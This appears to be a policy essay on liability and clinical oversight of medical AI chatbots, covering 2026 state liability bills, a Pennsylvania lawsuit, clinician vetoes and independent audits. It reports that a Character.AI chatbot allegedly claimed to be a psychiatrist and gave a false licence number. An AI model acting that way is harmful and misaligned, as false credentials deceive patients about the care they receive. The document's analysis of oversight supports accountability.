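State legislators introduced about 20 bills on liability for AI in 2026, and none had passed by July, according to Manatt Health. One would stop a developer from escaping liability by arguing that a clinician should have overridden the AI. Without such a rule, a company could pay a clinician to approve drafts at a speed that makes errors likely, then blame her for missing one. Another bill would extend malpractice to excessive reliance on AI. The two bills are compatible because a patient could have a claim against both the company and the clinician.

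A third proposal, now dead, would have treated chatbots as products and made their providers strictly liable for injuries, so users wouldn't have had to prove carelessness. Supporters of strict liability can argue that patients can't find out whether the fault lay in the model, the search or the protocol. But strict liability could lead companies to withdraw useful advice, especially for people who have no doctor to ask.

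Pennsylvania is testing a different argument in court. In May 2026, it sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, after one of its chatbots allegedly claimed to be a psychiatrist and gave a false licence number. The state argues that the company itself practised medicine without a licence. It is asking for a court order and doesn't have to prove that a patient was injured. Manatt Health's account mentions no ruling yet. Lawyers' predictions about how a court would decide this case, or the dispute over liability terms in Doctronic's contract, are still only commentary.

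### Authority and independence

A clinician who is responsible for a chatbot's safety needs to be able to stop a release. The EU's requirement that overseers have authority is a step towards this, and England's safety officer can refuse to approve the safety case. Utah's HB 452 requires companies to involve therapists if they want to use the optional legal defence, but it gives therapists no veto. If a therapist warns that a new model misses coded references to self-harm, the company can record her advice, release the model anyway and still describe her as part of the review process.

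The clinician also needs to see incident reports. Complaints may go to customer service, hospital reports to the legal department and software failures to the engineers. A clinician who sees only a monthly sample of transcripts could keep approving a protocol that has already injured someone.

Supporters of independent auditors point out that a reviewer's employer may save money if she agrees with the AI, as in the Doctronic pilot. An employee may also hesitate to delay a launch that her manager has promised to investors. In Utah's newer arrangement for Nolla, a physician chosen by the Medical Licensing Board oversees the reviews, which reduces that pressure. Connecticut plans to try having up to five independent organisations assess AI models. As introduced, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), a bill on companion chatbots, required suppliers to facilitate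 independent evaluation of their safety protocols.

Independent auditors have weaknesses too. They may depend on the company for the sample, miss a recent software change and leave once the report is finished. If the company chooses and pays the auditor, it can also hire a more lenient one next year. The Tessa case shows why access matters, since the association that offered the chatbot said it hadn't known about the generated replies. A clinician inside the company with the right to review every software change could have objected before launch.

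An insider can block a faulty update the same afternoon, so she needs a veto and direct access to the company's board. An outsider should run the audit that decides whether the service may reduce human review, because the company has money at stake in the outcome. That auditor should draw the sample from the complete log and publish the result. A small service may be unable to afford both roles, but it could share an auditor with others or ask a hospital that uses the chatbot to provide one.

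A formal veto may still be worthless if nobody dares to use it. A hospital choosing a chatbot can ask when the company's clinicians last delayed a release and what happened to it afterwards.
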